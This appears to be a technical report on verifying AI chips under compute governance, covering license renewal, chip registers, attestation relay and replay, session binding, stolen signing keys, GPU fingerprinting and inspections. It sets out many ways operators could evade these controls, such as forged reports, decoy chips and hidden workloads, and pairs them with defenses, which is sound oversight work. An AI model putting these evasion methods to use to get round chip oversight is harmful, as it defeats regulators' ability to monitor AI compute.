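| 1 day | 0 | 1 day | 0.24 million chip-hours |
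| 7 days | 0 | 7 days | 1.7 million chip-hours |
| 7 days | 3 | 28 days | 6.7 million chip-hours |
| 30 days | 11 | 360 days | 86 million chip-hours |

A year's supply of monthly licenses would make the scheme nearly useless in an emergency.

These figures count only the time a chip is running. A license measured in clock cycles has no expiry date, so a smuggler could leave a chip with three stored seven-day licenses in a warehouse for a year and then run it for 21 days. An expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that the operator couldn't set back.

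Without a date, the overseer also can't tell when a renewal is late, because a chip that does less work uses its allowance more slowly. The simplest solution is to require renewal on a fixed schedule, however much allowance is left. Suppose a license lasts three days but the operator must renew it daily. The overseer would notice a missing renewal after one day, and the chip could run for up to two more days. That leaves time to investigate or fix a fault before the chip stops.

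The embedded design would need a small change to work this way, because its blocks add each new license to the remaining allowance. If every daily license were worth three days, the chip would gain two days of spare allowance each day. After ten days, it could run for another 23 days without contact. The blocks should instead top up the allowance to a maximum of three days.

Licenses that last for days cannot replace the more frequent check-ins needed to detect a six-hour attack. But in the embedded design, the allowance is zero each time the chip powers on, so a chip that has been switched off needs a new license before it can work again. If a chip that normally renews every 24 hours requests a new license after nine hours, it has probably restarted. In the firmware design, the chip could start up with a stored license, so the overseer might not learn of the restart.

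### Preventing a stockpile

The firmware design lets chips store several licenses so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt work. Petrie suggests that regulators prevent operators from hoarding licenses by requiring a signed report showing that a chip has used its earlier ones before issuing more. A regulator could, for example, allow only two unused licenses per chip. Switching off the chip wipes out the rest of the license in use, but not the stored ones.

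For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes that the chip make a new request containing random data each time it starts. The embedded design uses nonces for the same purpose. A license works only for the block that generated the nonce, and only until the block replaces that nonce, so an operator cannot save the license for later or use it on another chip.

An operator could still try to build up allowance inside a running chip. Suppose the chip gets a three-day license at noon, and at one o'clock the operator says it has crashed and needs another. If the chip never stopped, the second license brings its allowance to almost six days. The maximum allowance would prevent this too. A signed boot count would show whether the crash happened.

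Smaller allowances also limit hoarding. O'Gara and colleagues point out that smaller allowances require more frequent renewals, and leave open how large each one should be.

### Raising an alarm or stopping the chip

A lapsed license could alert the overseer while the chip keeps working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, supports location checks that work this way, with software that could not slow or disable a chip even if it had moved to another country.

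If a lapsed license only raises an alarm, a stolen chip stays useful, and the operator has only legal or contractual reasons to renew. When a lapse also stops the chip, honest operators will rarely forget to renew, so a missed renewal is stronger evidence of tampering.

For example, suppose someone has disabled the license check on three chips in a large fleet, and those chips no longer request renewals. With an alarm-only license, careless operators might leave another 100 working chips unrenewed, so only 3 of the 103 silent chips would have been altered. With a halting license, honest operators might leave only one chip unrenewed at any time, so 3 of the 4 silent chips would have been altered. In practice, idle and broken chips would add to both totals.

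A wrongful stop is much more harmful than a wrongful alarm. If one renewal in 10,000 fails for an innocent reason, a fleet of 10,000 chips on one-day licenses would lose about one chip a day, and each loss could interrupt a training job running on thousands of other chips. With a three-day allowance and daily renewals, a chip would stop only after three failed attempts in a row, so isolated faults would almost never stop one.

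The greater danger is a failure that affects every chip, such as a four-day outage at the issuer. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, stopping 10,000 chips for a day would cost $480,000, not counting the harm to anyone who depends on the models running on those chips.

Slowing the chip is less drastic than stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1 percent of its performance. Nvidia already does something similar in its software for running GPUs in virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one). An unlicensed GPU runs at full capability for 20 minutes, then gradually slows. This helps a customer with a temporary fault, but a hostile operator could keep restarting the machine to avoid the slowdown.

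RAND's proposal resembles Intel On Demand, which charged customers to unlock features already present in their processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, Intel archived the program's code in November 2025 and appears to have abandoned it. Customers had complained about paying twice for the same hardware. Their complaint suggests that buyers dislike hardware that needs permission to run, though it is little evidence of whether licensing works technically.

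Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow some uses without a license. It might permit small clusters, or approved models running with their safeguards. This would reduce the harm from a mistake and limit the issuer's power over owners. However, the overseer could not reliably force owners to update the baseline, so any loophole might be permanent.

An overseer could also combine these responses by raising an alarm after the first missed renewal, slowing the chip a few days later, and stopping it only if the problem remained unresolved. A stop should be reversible. Petrie and colleagues describe a mechanism that permanently disables a chip by blowing tiny fuses, but it activates only when sensors detect someone breaking into the chip's enclosure. They keep it separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

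### Reconciling renewals with the register

A missing renewal, like a missed check-in, is noticeable only if the chip is registered. CNAS says licensing would need a way to track who owns each chip, along with some inspections. A later proposal from CNAS (2025) would require companies to notify the US government of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which would supply much of the data for a register. Ansari describes a register that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction.

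*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a 2024 memo, argues that chips able to check their own compliance would make a central register unnecessary. This may be true if nobody can bypass the checks. But the register is most useful when someone has bypassed them, because a chip that can run without a license has no need to request one, and the register would show the missing request.

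Suppose a site has 10,000 registered chips, and 9,700 renew their licenses one week. The operator lists 180 of the rest as spares, 70 as under repair and 40 as retired, which leaves ten unexplained. The overseer would start with those ten but should also check some of the other 290, since a supposed spare could be running with its license check disabled.

| Operator's explanation | Evidence the overseer could accept |
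|---|---|
| Spare or switched off | The chip starts and signs a new report when the overseer selects it at random |
| Under repair | A signed record from the repair center, and a full attestation when the chip returns |
| Sold | Confirmation from buyer and seller, followed by renewals from the new site |
| Lost or stolen | A prompt report, followed by a block on new licenses for that chip |
| Retired | Witnessed destruction, or return to the chipmaker |

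Petrie and colleagues suggest that a government could show that a chip is idle by proving that it has not issued the chip a license. They note that this is harder than proving that a license exists. The proof would also show only that the chip had no permission to run, so the other side would have to trust that the chip still needed a license to run.

The overseer's records can also show a chip as active when it is not. Nvidia (2025) warns that when virtual machines lose power without shutting down properly, their licenses stay in use on the server for seven days. A similar system for chips could make this error for days after a chip had failed or been taken out of the building.

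Petrie recommends unannounced inspections where possible, and would stop issuing licenses for any chips that turned out to be missing. Inspectors need to do more than count servers. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a 2026 analysis from a British think tank, describes how smugglers can pass audits with non-working replicas while they send the real chips elsewhere. Photographs of crushed circuit boards or a recycler's certificate could likewise be for replicas rather than the real chips.

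Better proof of retirement would link the chip's digital identity to the physical chip being destroyed. An inspector could send the chip a nonce, check its signed answer, and then watch it being shredded. A dead chip can't sign anything, so operators could instead return it to the chipmaker, which could examine the silicon before destroying it. The register should keep the retired chip's ID permanently, so that any later license request under that ID raises an alarm.

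### Protecting the license issuer

Whoever holds the signing key decides which chips can run. *Resourced Authority* (2026) calls this key "the locus of governance authority." A thief with a copy of the key could issue unlimited licenses to every chip that accepts its signature. Those chips would no longer need the real issuer, so a drop in renewals might reveal the theft. But a careful operator would keep renewing as usual and use the forged licenses for extra computing.

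Petrie recommends storing keys in certified secure hardware and using a different key for each batch of chips, so that one theft doesn't affect them all. Whether a stolen key can be replaced depends on the design. The firmware version stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, so an update can change it, but anyone who stole the chipmaker's signing key could change it too. The embedded version builds the key into the circuit, so neither a thief nor the issuer can replace it.

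If every copy of the signing key were destroyed, the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. Licenses should last long enough for communications to be restored after an outage, or for new licenses to be delivered another way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also allow licenses to be delivered on physical media.

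An issuer could also abuse its power by refusing licenses to a rival company or country. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would reject a system that gave one authority so much leverage. In the firmware proposal, Petrie says chipmakers have commercial interests and so probably should not decide who gets a license, though they could distribute licenses a regulator has approved.

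Several parties could share the decision. Petrie and colleagues consider licenses signed by any one of a group of governments, by a majority or by all of them. If k of n governments must sign, forging a license takes k stolen keys, and blocking one takes n − k + 1 refusals. With five governments:

| Signatures required | Stolen keys needed to forge a license | Refusals or lost keys needed to block one |
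|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 5 |
| Any three | 3 | 3 |
| All five | 5 | 1 |

If one signature is enough, any government can license chips that the other four want to stop. If all five must sign, any government can shut down every chip by refusing. A majority rule is probably best for routine renewals, but it doesn't protect a country if enough of the others turn against it. A baseline ruleset would give that country some protection.

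Ansari notes that multiparty approval has no prototype and that nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory does not respond. If chips needed daily renewals approved by three of five governments, renewals could continue with two governments offline. If a third also stopped responding, every chip would begin using up its last allowance.

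## False reports made without the chip's key

Check-ins and license renewals are only as reliable as the reports behind them. Nobody can forge a chip's signature while its attestation key stays inside the chip, but an operator might still misrepresent a genuine report. Software on the server could also change unsigned readings, and an intermediary could withhold reports of problems.

| False report | Check that exposes it | Main cost |
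|---|---|---|
| An old report sent again | A nonce or a rising counter | One request per report, or one stored number per chip |
| Another chip's report | Comparison with the expected chip's key | A complete register of chips |
| A genuine report passed on by a different machine | Binding the report to the connection | Changes to some network equipment |
| Readings that host software has altered | Signatures made inside the chip | New firmware and possibly new hardware |
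| A bad verdict that an intermediary holds back | Deadlines, direct queries and a public log | Extra messages, and someone to compare the records |

### Old reports and other chips' reports

Replay, sending an old report again, is the easiest of these to catch because the report's nonce or counter will be out of date. The counters in the framework by Spina and colleagues are 64 bits long, so an overseer of 10,000 chips would need to store only 80 kilobytes. The counter rises by one with each message, so a jump from 43 to 45 also shows that a message is missing. Some messaging systems deliver a message twice to make sure it arrives, so a repeat within seconds is probably harmless, but a March report that turns up again in June is much more suspicious.

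In a relay attack, someone passes off another device's report as their own device's. This is harder to catch because the report can be new. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik, 2020) gives the example of a confidential meeting where the host asks each phone to prove that its microphone is off. An attendee could record the meeting on one phone and pass on the proof from another phone elsewhere. The host can confirm that a genuine phone answered, but not that it was the one in the room.

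Security researchers call this a cuckoo attack. According to *simTPM* (2019), the preferred defenses are to hardwire the connection to the security chip or to know the intended machine's public key in advance. A register of enrolled chips gives the overseer each chip's public key. If chip 17 is due to report but the signature belongs to chip 18, the check fails.

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) built a system in which an organization certifies the unique ID of each of its server processors. A verifier then compares that ID with the one in the attested report. This comparison added about five milliseconds in tests. The system relies on the organization being honest and keeping attackers away from its machines. In chip oversight, the organization might be the attacker, so the overseer or another trusted party should issue the certificates.

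### Tying a report to one encrypted connection

A relayed report can also come from the right chip. Suppose the overseer connects to a server that supposedly contains chip 17, but the chip is in another building. The server forwards the nonce to the chip and returns the chip's answer. The key, signature and nonce are all correct, but the overseer is connected to the wrong machine. Any logs or usage figures this machine sends would seem to come from the one that contains chip 17.

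Spina and colleagues give this relay problem as the main reason to bind an attested report to one encrypted connection. Most encrypted internet connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS). In the opening exchange, called the handshake, the server presents a public key and the two sides agree on secret keys for the session. An ordinary TLS certificate identifies the server's owner but doesn't describe the server's hardware or software.

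The framework has seven requirements for binding. In chip oversight, the client would be the overseer's verifier.

| Requirement | What has to happen | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| TB-1: key commitment | The report contains a value tied to the connection's public key, such as its hash | A report from one machine used on another machine's connection |
| TB-2: freshness | The report contains a nonce, a trusted timestamp or a hardware counter | An old report |
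| TB-3: client verification | The client compares the two keys and rejects the session if they differ | A binding that nobody checks |
| TB-4: certificate pinning | The client should accept only the same certificate until the session ends | A switch to another machine after the check |
| TB-5: key protection | The implementer discloses how the machine protects the connection's private key | A key that other software can copy |
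| TB-6: binding method | The implementer discloses whether binding happens during or after the handshake | Known weaknesses in some methods |
| TB-7: current status (optional) | The machine answers later questions about its attestation status | A change after the first check |

In the example, the report would contain the hash of the key used by chip 17's server. The overseer's connection would have a different key, so the verifier would reject it.

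The connection ends at the server's main processor, not at the GPU, so the framework also ties the GPU's nonce to the connection. A correct answer shows that the GPU responded to a request for this connection, but not that the GPU is in that server.

TB-6 has become more important since MITRE published the draft in May 2026. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used a formal model to prove that none of the seven methods they analyzed for binding a report during the handshake prevents relay. One method puts the server's public key in the report, and another adds a nonce to it. The model allows for an attacker who has learned the private key that the attested machine uses for the connection.

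Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, and argue that the binding must include a secret shared by the two sides. Some developers have already switched. The MITRE draft allows either method as long as the implementer discloses which one it uses, but an overseer should accept only reports bound after the handshake. This adds an extra exchange of messages per connection, which is trivial for hourly check-ins.

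Network equipment is a bigger practical problem. Many data centers have load balancers or security filters that end an encrypted connection, inspect the traffic and open a new connection to the server. The verifier then sees the equipment's key instead of the server's, so the comparison fails even when everyone is honest. Spina and colleagues say this affects most real deployments. They recommend load balancers that pass encrypted traffic through without decrypting it. Another option is a second encrypted channel inside the first. Some companies already use this, but there is no standard for it yet.

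*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests the one-time key material a server creates for each connection and blocks the server's outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. The system works with existing TLS software and certificates, so applications may need no changes.

### When the operator controls both machines

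Session binding was designed for customers who want to confirm that their data is going to an attested machine. It relies on the software on that machine to keep the connection's private key secret. In chip oversight, one operator may control the machine containing the genuine chip, a second machine that communicates on the chip's behalf, and the software on both. If the two machines shared a private key, a connection to either would match the report. The overseer would therefore have to reject any software that lets the operator copy the key. TB-5 requires disclosure of how the key is protected but sets no minimum standard.

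Even perfect binding would show only that the overseer is connected to a machine running approved software. The operator could use that machine for reporting and do other work elsewhere. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that the other work could even run on the same hardware, in a second virtual machine that the first cannot detect. She estimates that a data center with 10,000 GPUs could reach a proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 100 days by diverting 1 percent of its computing this way.

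*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes research that divides the problem into existence checking and residence checking. Existence checking confirms that a genuine security chip answered, and ordinary attestation can do this. Residence checking confirms that the chip is inside a particular device.

According to De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, a direct cable to the device would not be enough for residence checking, because software on the device could forward the questions to a chip elsewhere. Their solution uses a person's fingerprint as the challenge, since another machine cannot easily copy a finger in real time. AI accelerators have no fingerprint readers, but an inspector could provide similar evidence by watching a chip respond on site.

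*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links a processor's attested report to a TPM in the same chassis. The cloud provider certifies the TPM and so vouches for the machine's location. Sakurai cites a delay of 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM's signed statement, which would hardly matter for periodic check-ins. Trust is a greater problem, because the paper assumes that a cloud provider would not risk its reputation by attacking its own machines. An overseer could not rely on that assumption, so it would need someone other than the provider to certify and inspect the chassis.

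### Altered readings and withheld verdicts

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that anyone with enough control over the server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Comparing the readings with each other or with those from an electricity meter can reveal some changes, but a signature made inside the chip would reveal any later edit.

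The chip would have to sign the readings together with a nonce or counter, or the operator could resubmit signed readings from a quiet day. It could collect readings for an hour and sign one hash of them all instead of signing each one. Chipmakers might be able to add this with new firmware if the security processor can read the sensors directly. Otherwise, they would need to change the hardware. A signature also can't correct a reading that was already wrong when it reached the chip, for example because someone had altered a power sensor on the circuit board.

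The overseer may also depend on an intermediary to pass on verdicts. In the MITRE framework, a program called the appraiser runs inside or next to the machine's protected environment and checks the evidence there. A second program, the publisher, sends the signed results to the organization that relies on them. The raw evidence stays on the machine, which protects privacy but leaves the organization dependent on both programs.

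Spina and colleagues call the risk that a publisher will suppress failures or resend old passes "the lying publisher problem." Their framework has three defenses:

- The publisher doesn't have the keys that sign the evidence, so it can't forge a pass.
- The recipient stops trusting the machine if no signed update arrives by a deadline.
- A public append-only log records the results, so anyone can compare them with what the publisher sent.

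The publisher is also supposed to announce a failure when a machine goes silent. A dishonest publisher could withhold that announcement too, so an overseer should rely on the recipient's own deadline instead.

An append-only log accepts new entries and makes any change or deletion of old ones detectable. If the log contains a failure at 2:05 p.m. and the publisher reported a pass, the mismatch exposes the false report. This works only if the failure reaches the log independently of the publisher, which could otherwise omit it from both the log and its report.

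At the framework's default of one check a minute, 10,000 machines would produce 14.4 million entries a day. A site could cut this to 1,440 by logging one hash each minute that covers all its verdicts. The hashes would also hide individual results from the public, while the overseer could request the full list and check it against them. But the log is of little use unless someone regularly compares the records.

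The overseer can also check the publisher's latest verdict on a randomly chosen chip by sending the chip a nonce and comparing its signed answer with the verdict. If a publisher is hiding failures on 50 of 10,000 chips and the overseer queries 100 random chips a day, the overseer has about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one hidden failure each day and a 97 percent chance over a week. If the operator blocked the queries, the missing answers would be suspicious.

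Some attestation systems combine many devices' reports into one. Ahmadi and colleagues found that several such protocols return only one yes or no for the whole group. An overseer should also ask for the individual signed reports, at least for a random sample, to check the combined answer.

### Evidence that the reporting chip does the work

To show that a reporting chip is also doing the declared work, the overseer needs evidence that is hard to produce anywhere else. One approach is to set a task with a tight time limit, as *SAGE* (2022) did to check code running on Nvidia GPUs of the A100's generation. A program computes a checksum of itself, and the verifier checks both the answer and how long it took. Altered code should give the wrong answer or take noticeably longer.

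Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tested several kinds of timed task. Some keep the GPU's computing circuits busy and show how much capacity other programs are using, but they use a lot of power. A test that uses less power stores a large block of random data in the GPU's fast memory. At unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart in their experiments, the verifier asks for a calculation that needs this data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for another model, the answer arrives late.

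Monfared, Ganji and colleagues also use tiny rounding differences in the GPU's arithmetic to identify its model. These differences don't distinguish one GPU from another of the same model. The researchers accept this because they want to know what kind of hardware is working. For tamper detection it is a serious gap, since a chip could sign an answer that another GPU of the same model had computed.

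In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) try to identify an individual GPU by measuring how long each of its processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. The pattern of delays hardly changed during a six-hour test at full load. It also distinguished two GPUs perfectly, but they were different models, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for evidence that GPUs of the same model can be told apart. They acknowledge that someone with physical control of the machine could refuse to run the test. An overseer would need to vary the test each time, or a saved pattern might pass as a new one.

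Measuring a chip's electric current gives more direct evidence because the sensor can belong to the overseer. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program trained on these recordings then flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference (running a finished model), usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate.

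The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of data that set the alarm threshold. The program then missed one kind of hidden training completely but still caught ordinary training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and protect the probe afterward. The experiment used one GPU and a small model and did not include an operator who adjusted the hidden work to fool the detector.

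An overseer could combine these methods by sending a timed task at a random moment, requiring the chip to sign the answer, and checking that the current in its power cable changed as expected at the same time. A twin could still compute the answer if the operator made the reporting chip imitate the task's power use. Preventing this would require an answer that depends on physical features of the reporting chip, as in the PUFatt design, which remains unproven on AI accelerators.

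## What remains when a chip's signing key has been extracted

The checks on a report's origin depend on the attestation key staying inside the chip. Once someone has copied the key, a valid signature shows only that the signer has it. An operator could put chip 17's key on a laptop and have the laptop answer every request. Its reports would look genuine because the laptop could sign each new nonce, raise the counter by one each time and give Nvidia's published reference values as its measurements.

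A forged report can hide that a chip has left the building. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes an operator who moves a chip and leaves a decoy behind to answer location checks with the chip's key. A forged report can also hide prohibited firmware on a chip that never moved. Evidence that exposes a missing chip may not reveal changed firmware, so the overseer needs ways to detect both.

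### Host processor keys and GPU keys

In October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, academic researchers with physical access and inexpensive equipment extracted attestation keys from current server processors and used them to defeat checks on Nvidia GPUs. Some of the keys came from fully updated machines that still had trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025), so a verifier looking for missing updates would have found nothing wrong with those machines.

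These keys belonged to host processors, the servers' main processors. A host processor and a GPU sign separate evidence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the remote customer checks both an Intel processor's signed statement about the virtual machine's software and a report from the GPU. Someone with the processor's key can forge the statement but still needs the GPU's key to forge the report.

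That distinction helps an overseer more than a cloud customer. In the setup that Gu and colleagues studied, the program that checks the GPU runs inside the virtual machine. If the evidence about that machine is false, the program's result for the GPU can't be trusted either. An overseer could instead send a nonce to the GPU and use its own server to check the signature on the response. The GPU's measurements would still be good evidence, but the overseer could no longer trust the host server's reports about its operating system or which GPUs it contains.

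Nobody appears to have published an extraction of the identity key from an Nvidia data center GPU. Gu and colleagues found evidence that only one security processor inside the GPU can read this key. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that Nvidia's protections cover "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated" ones. Tee and Happel think laboratory tools that have worked on other chips could extract the key. The lack of a published attack is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders know little about the design and Hopper was the first Nvidia generation to use it.

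### How the chipmakers responded

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are outside its security model. The affected products are its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 processors. AMD (2025) also considers physical attacks out of scope and said it did not plan a fix.

Nvidia lists basic physical attacks among the threats it covers, but it relies on the makers of host processors to protect data in the server's memory, and those companies exclude physical attacks. A customer who reads only Nvidia's white paper might therefore expect more protection than the whole server provides.

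AMD has since been more flexible about a different attack that also requires physical access. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD says the attack is outside its security model but lists fixes released on December 2, 2025. For each affected processor line, AMD gives a "platform info bit," which presumably lets a verifier check whether a machine has the fix.

Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack in January 2026. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. This should make data moving between chips harder to read, but it does not prove that the signing keys are safe from someone who owns the rack, since the October 2025 attack also compromised encrypted data.

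### One identity in two places

A copied key creates two devices with the same identity, and their reports may conflict. Makers of security keys, the small devices people use to log in to websites, already use such conflicts to detect copies. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) explains that the device and the website each keep a counter that rises with every login. Suppose a thief copies a device when its counter is at 500 and uses the copy to log in 20 times. When the owner next logs in, the original device sends 501, but the website expects a number above 520 and raises an alarm.

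Conflicting counters expose a copy only if an honest owner keeps using the original chip. The owner of an AI chip may have made the copy, and can then have it send every report while keeping the original from contacting the overseer, so the counters never conflict.

*Defending Against Attack on the Cloned* (2024), which studies the messaging protocol Signal, describes a stronger design. Each message includes a record of earlier messages, so a copy that sends its own messages soon has a different history from the original. This would stop an outsider who copied a chip's key in March and tried to use it in June without seeing the reports sent in between. An operator could still get around it, because it sees every report that crosses its network and can keep the copy's history up to date.

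Researchers working on wireless sensors tried to detect copied devices by counting how often each key was in use across a network. *Replication Attack Mitigations for Static and Mobile WSN* (2011) criticizes this method for missing many copies and raising many false alarms, and notes that a malicious device may not report its keys honestly. An overseer with a register has an easier task, because each chip should have exactly one active identity at one site.

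Duplicate checks are therefore most useful when the chip and the copy of its key end up with different people. If a smuggler sells chip 17 and leaves a copy of its key at the old site, the buyer may later try to register the chip. The overseer would then receive reports from two places and could ask both parties to produce the chip.

### Computing tasks with a deadline

Someone with a stolen key can sign reports from a laptop, but the laptop cannot compute as fast as an accelerator. An overseer could therefore send a chip a new computing task and reject an answer that arrives late. *SAGE*, which checks code on an A100 GPU, needs no secret inside the GPU that an attacker could steal.

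In its fastest version, the task took 0.4941 seconds on average, and SAGE rejected anything slower than 0.4964 seconds. Adding one unnecessary instruction to a loop of 428 raised even the minimum time to 0.4966 seconds, only 0.2 milliseconds over the limit. Internet delays can easily vary by more than that, and SAGE assumes that the verifier runs in the same machine as the GPU.

The verifier ran in a protected area of an Intel host processor. Intel says researchers have since used physical access to attack that technology too. An overseer would need either its own sealed device in the server or a longer task that remains useful despite network delays.

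Longer tasks could help find missing chips if the overseer tests the whole site at once. Suppose 10,000 registered chips each receive a different ten-second task, but the operator has moved 1,000 of them away. If the tasks cannot be split between chips, at least 1,000 answers will take about 20 seconds. Ordinary network delays are too short to explain the extra ten seconds. Testing one chip at a time would be much weaker, because a single spare GPU could answer for all the missing ones.

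An operator could still pass the timed test by using unregistered chips, or newer ones that can finish two tasks in the time allowed for one. SAGE assumes that the forger has no faster GPU, but an overseer could not rely on that. The operator could also forward the tasks to the missing chips, since even sending data around the world adds only a fraction of a second.

Timed tasks reveal even less about prohibited work on chips that never moved. The operator could pause the work for ten seconds, answer the test and resume. SAGE can check that a particular program is running unaltered, but an operator could load that program just for the test. Frequent tests at random times would make these workarounds more disruptive, but would also interrupt honest operators' work.

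### Recognizing a chip by its physical differences

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by a physical fingerprint instead of a key. In their test, the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter, and each records the number it reads, which shows its place in the order. Tiny manufacturing differences affect this order, so the full list of results varies from one GPU to another.

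A random number called a seed determines the delays and which parts of the GPU take part in each race. A different seed gives a different fingerprint, so an operator cannot reuse an old one. The overseer records a chip's fingerprints for many seeds before sale and later asks the chip for one of them.

The researchers ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 rented H200 GPUs, 480 runs in total. They used eight runs per GPU and seed as the register and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time. These GPUs were all the same model, so the test is more relevant to chip identity than one that compares different models. But similar fingerprints would be more common in a register of 100,000 chips, and the researchers have not shown that the answers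 stay stable after years of use, transport or large temperature changes.

Registering enough answers would also take time. A new seed every day for five years would require 1,825 seeds. Registering them would take almost 12 hours per chip, at eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run. One seed a week would take less than two hours.

The fingerprint is less useful for finding a chip's location. If the 2.9-second running time varied by 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, a signal could travel about 2,900 kilometers through optical fiber and back in that time. A forger might gain more time by running the chip's clock faster or finding a quicker way to compute the answer. Tee and Happel recommend developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that a forger who can predict one may still fail the next.

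A matching fingerprint also doesn't show which firmware the chip is running. If chip 17 is still in its server but runs prohibited firmware, it could give the correct fingerprint while the laptop signs a false report.

PUFatt, a design by Kong and colleagues, mixes a chip's physical answers into a check of its memory. This would close the gap but creates another secret, the verifier's model of the chip's delays. Anyone who stole that model could calculate the answers too. Kong and colleagues therefore suggest reading the delays once at the factory and then permanently disabling the connection used to do so. This protects the chip but leaves the manufacturer with a valuable collection of models. Machine learning can also predict the answers of many circuits of this type from enough known answers, so PUFatt scrambles the answers before they leave the circuit.

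### Outages, meters and inspections

If the chip missed check-ins while the operator was extracting its key, the overseer still has a record of that gap even after the operator starts forging reports. But a careful operator would avoid an unexplained gap by taking the key during approved maintenance, before enrollment, or by a method that leaves the chip running.

Electricity meters can also expose a forged report that working chips are idle. The operator could avoid this by reporting the true power use and lying only about the firmware or the type of work. If it had moved the chips elsewhere, it could run other equipment to draw the power they would have used, or report that they were idle.

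The results of a physical examination are harder to fake than remote reports. An inspector can disconnect a chip from the operator's network, attach it to trusted equipment and ask for a signed report. If the measurements differ from those in the report the overseer received that morning, either the firmware has changed since then or the earlier report was false. The operator might restore approved firmware before an announced visit, so the inspector should arrive at short notice and choose which chips to examine.

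Random selection is also a good way to detect missing chips. If 100 of 10,000 chips are gone, an inspector who asks to see 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one missing chip. The inspector should check each chip's fingerprint as well as its signature, because a replacement chip could contain the stolen key.

Even a close examination may not show that someone copied the key, since some extraction methods leave no visible damage. Laboratories can remove a chip's layers one by one and scan them, but this destroys the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the concern that scanning even a sample of chips may be too slow for timely detection, because modern chips can have up to 100 layers. The scans are also meant to find altered circuits, and a key can be extracted without altering any.

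### Limiting the damage from one chip

The most important precaution is to give every chip its own key, so that an operator who wants false reports from 1,000 chips has to extract 1,000 keys. The cost per key may fall quickly after the first, however. The FIDO2 study cites an attack that copied one Google security key in ten hours with $12,000 of equipment. The attacker could reuse the equipment, so copying 1,000 such devices would mainly require 10,000 hours of work, or about five years for one person working full time. Extracting an accelerator's key would probably be much harder, but the key might also be worth much more.

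Unique keys help only if the verifier checks which key signed the report. If it accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker could use one stolen key to fake reports from every site. Checking for a particular processor in each server would limit the false reports to the server whose key was stolen.

A chip could also recreate its key each time it starts, instead of storing it, by using a physically unclonable function, which derives the key from physical differences between chips. An attacker would then find no stored key in a chip without power, but might be able to extract the key while the chip was running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests either a private key or a physically unclonable function as a chip's identity, and expects chip identity verification to take one to three years to develop.

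Short-lived certificates limit how long some stolen keys remain useful. If a thief has only an H100's attestation key, which depends partly on its firmware, a firmware update gives the chip a new key and the overseer can refuse the old one. A thief with the identity key could probably calculate the new attestation key and certify it. An expiry date would then help only if renewing the certificate required something the thief could not do with the key alone, such as presenting the chip to an inspector.

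Revoking a stolen key cuts it off immediately, but someone has to discover the theft first. Revoking one host processor's key would not stop the operator, who could extract another from any affected server. An overseer should probably treat reports from the processors in those servers as useful against remote hackers but not against an operator with physical access.

After revoking a key, the overseer has to decide which earlier reports to discard. Suppose an inspector confirmed a chip's condition on March 1 and the overseer discovers on September 1 that the key was stolen. Unless other evidence shows when the theft happened, all six months of reports are in doubt.

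Re-enrollment would start with a physical examination at a trusted site. If the signing key is in a replaceable module, the inspector can install a new module and record its public key. An Nvidia GPU's identity key is in permanent fuses, so the owner cannot replace it. Such a chip might still be usable under closer supervision, with sealed meters and frequent visits, but its signature would no longer count as evidence. The overseer should plan for this case, because an honest owner could lose the use of expensive chips after a thief copied their keys.

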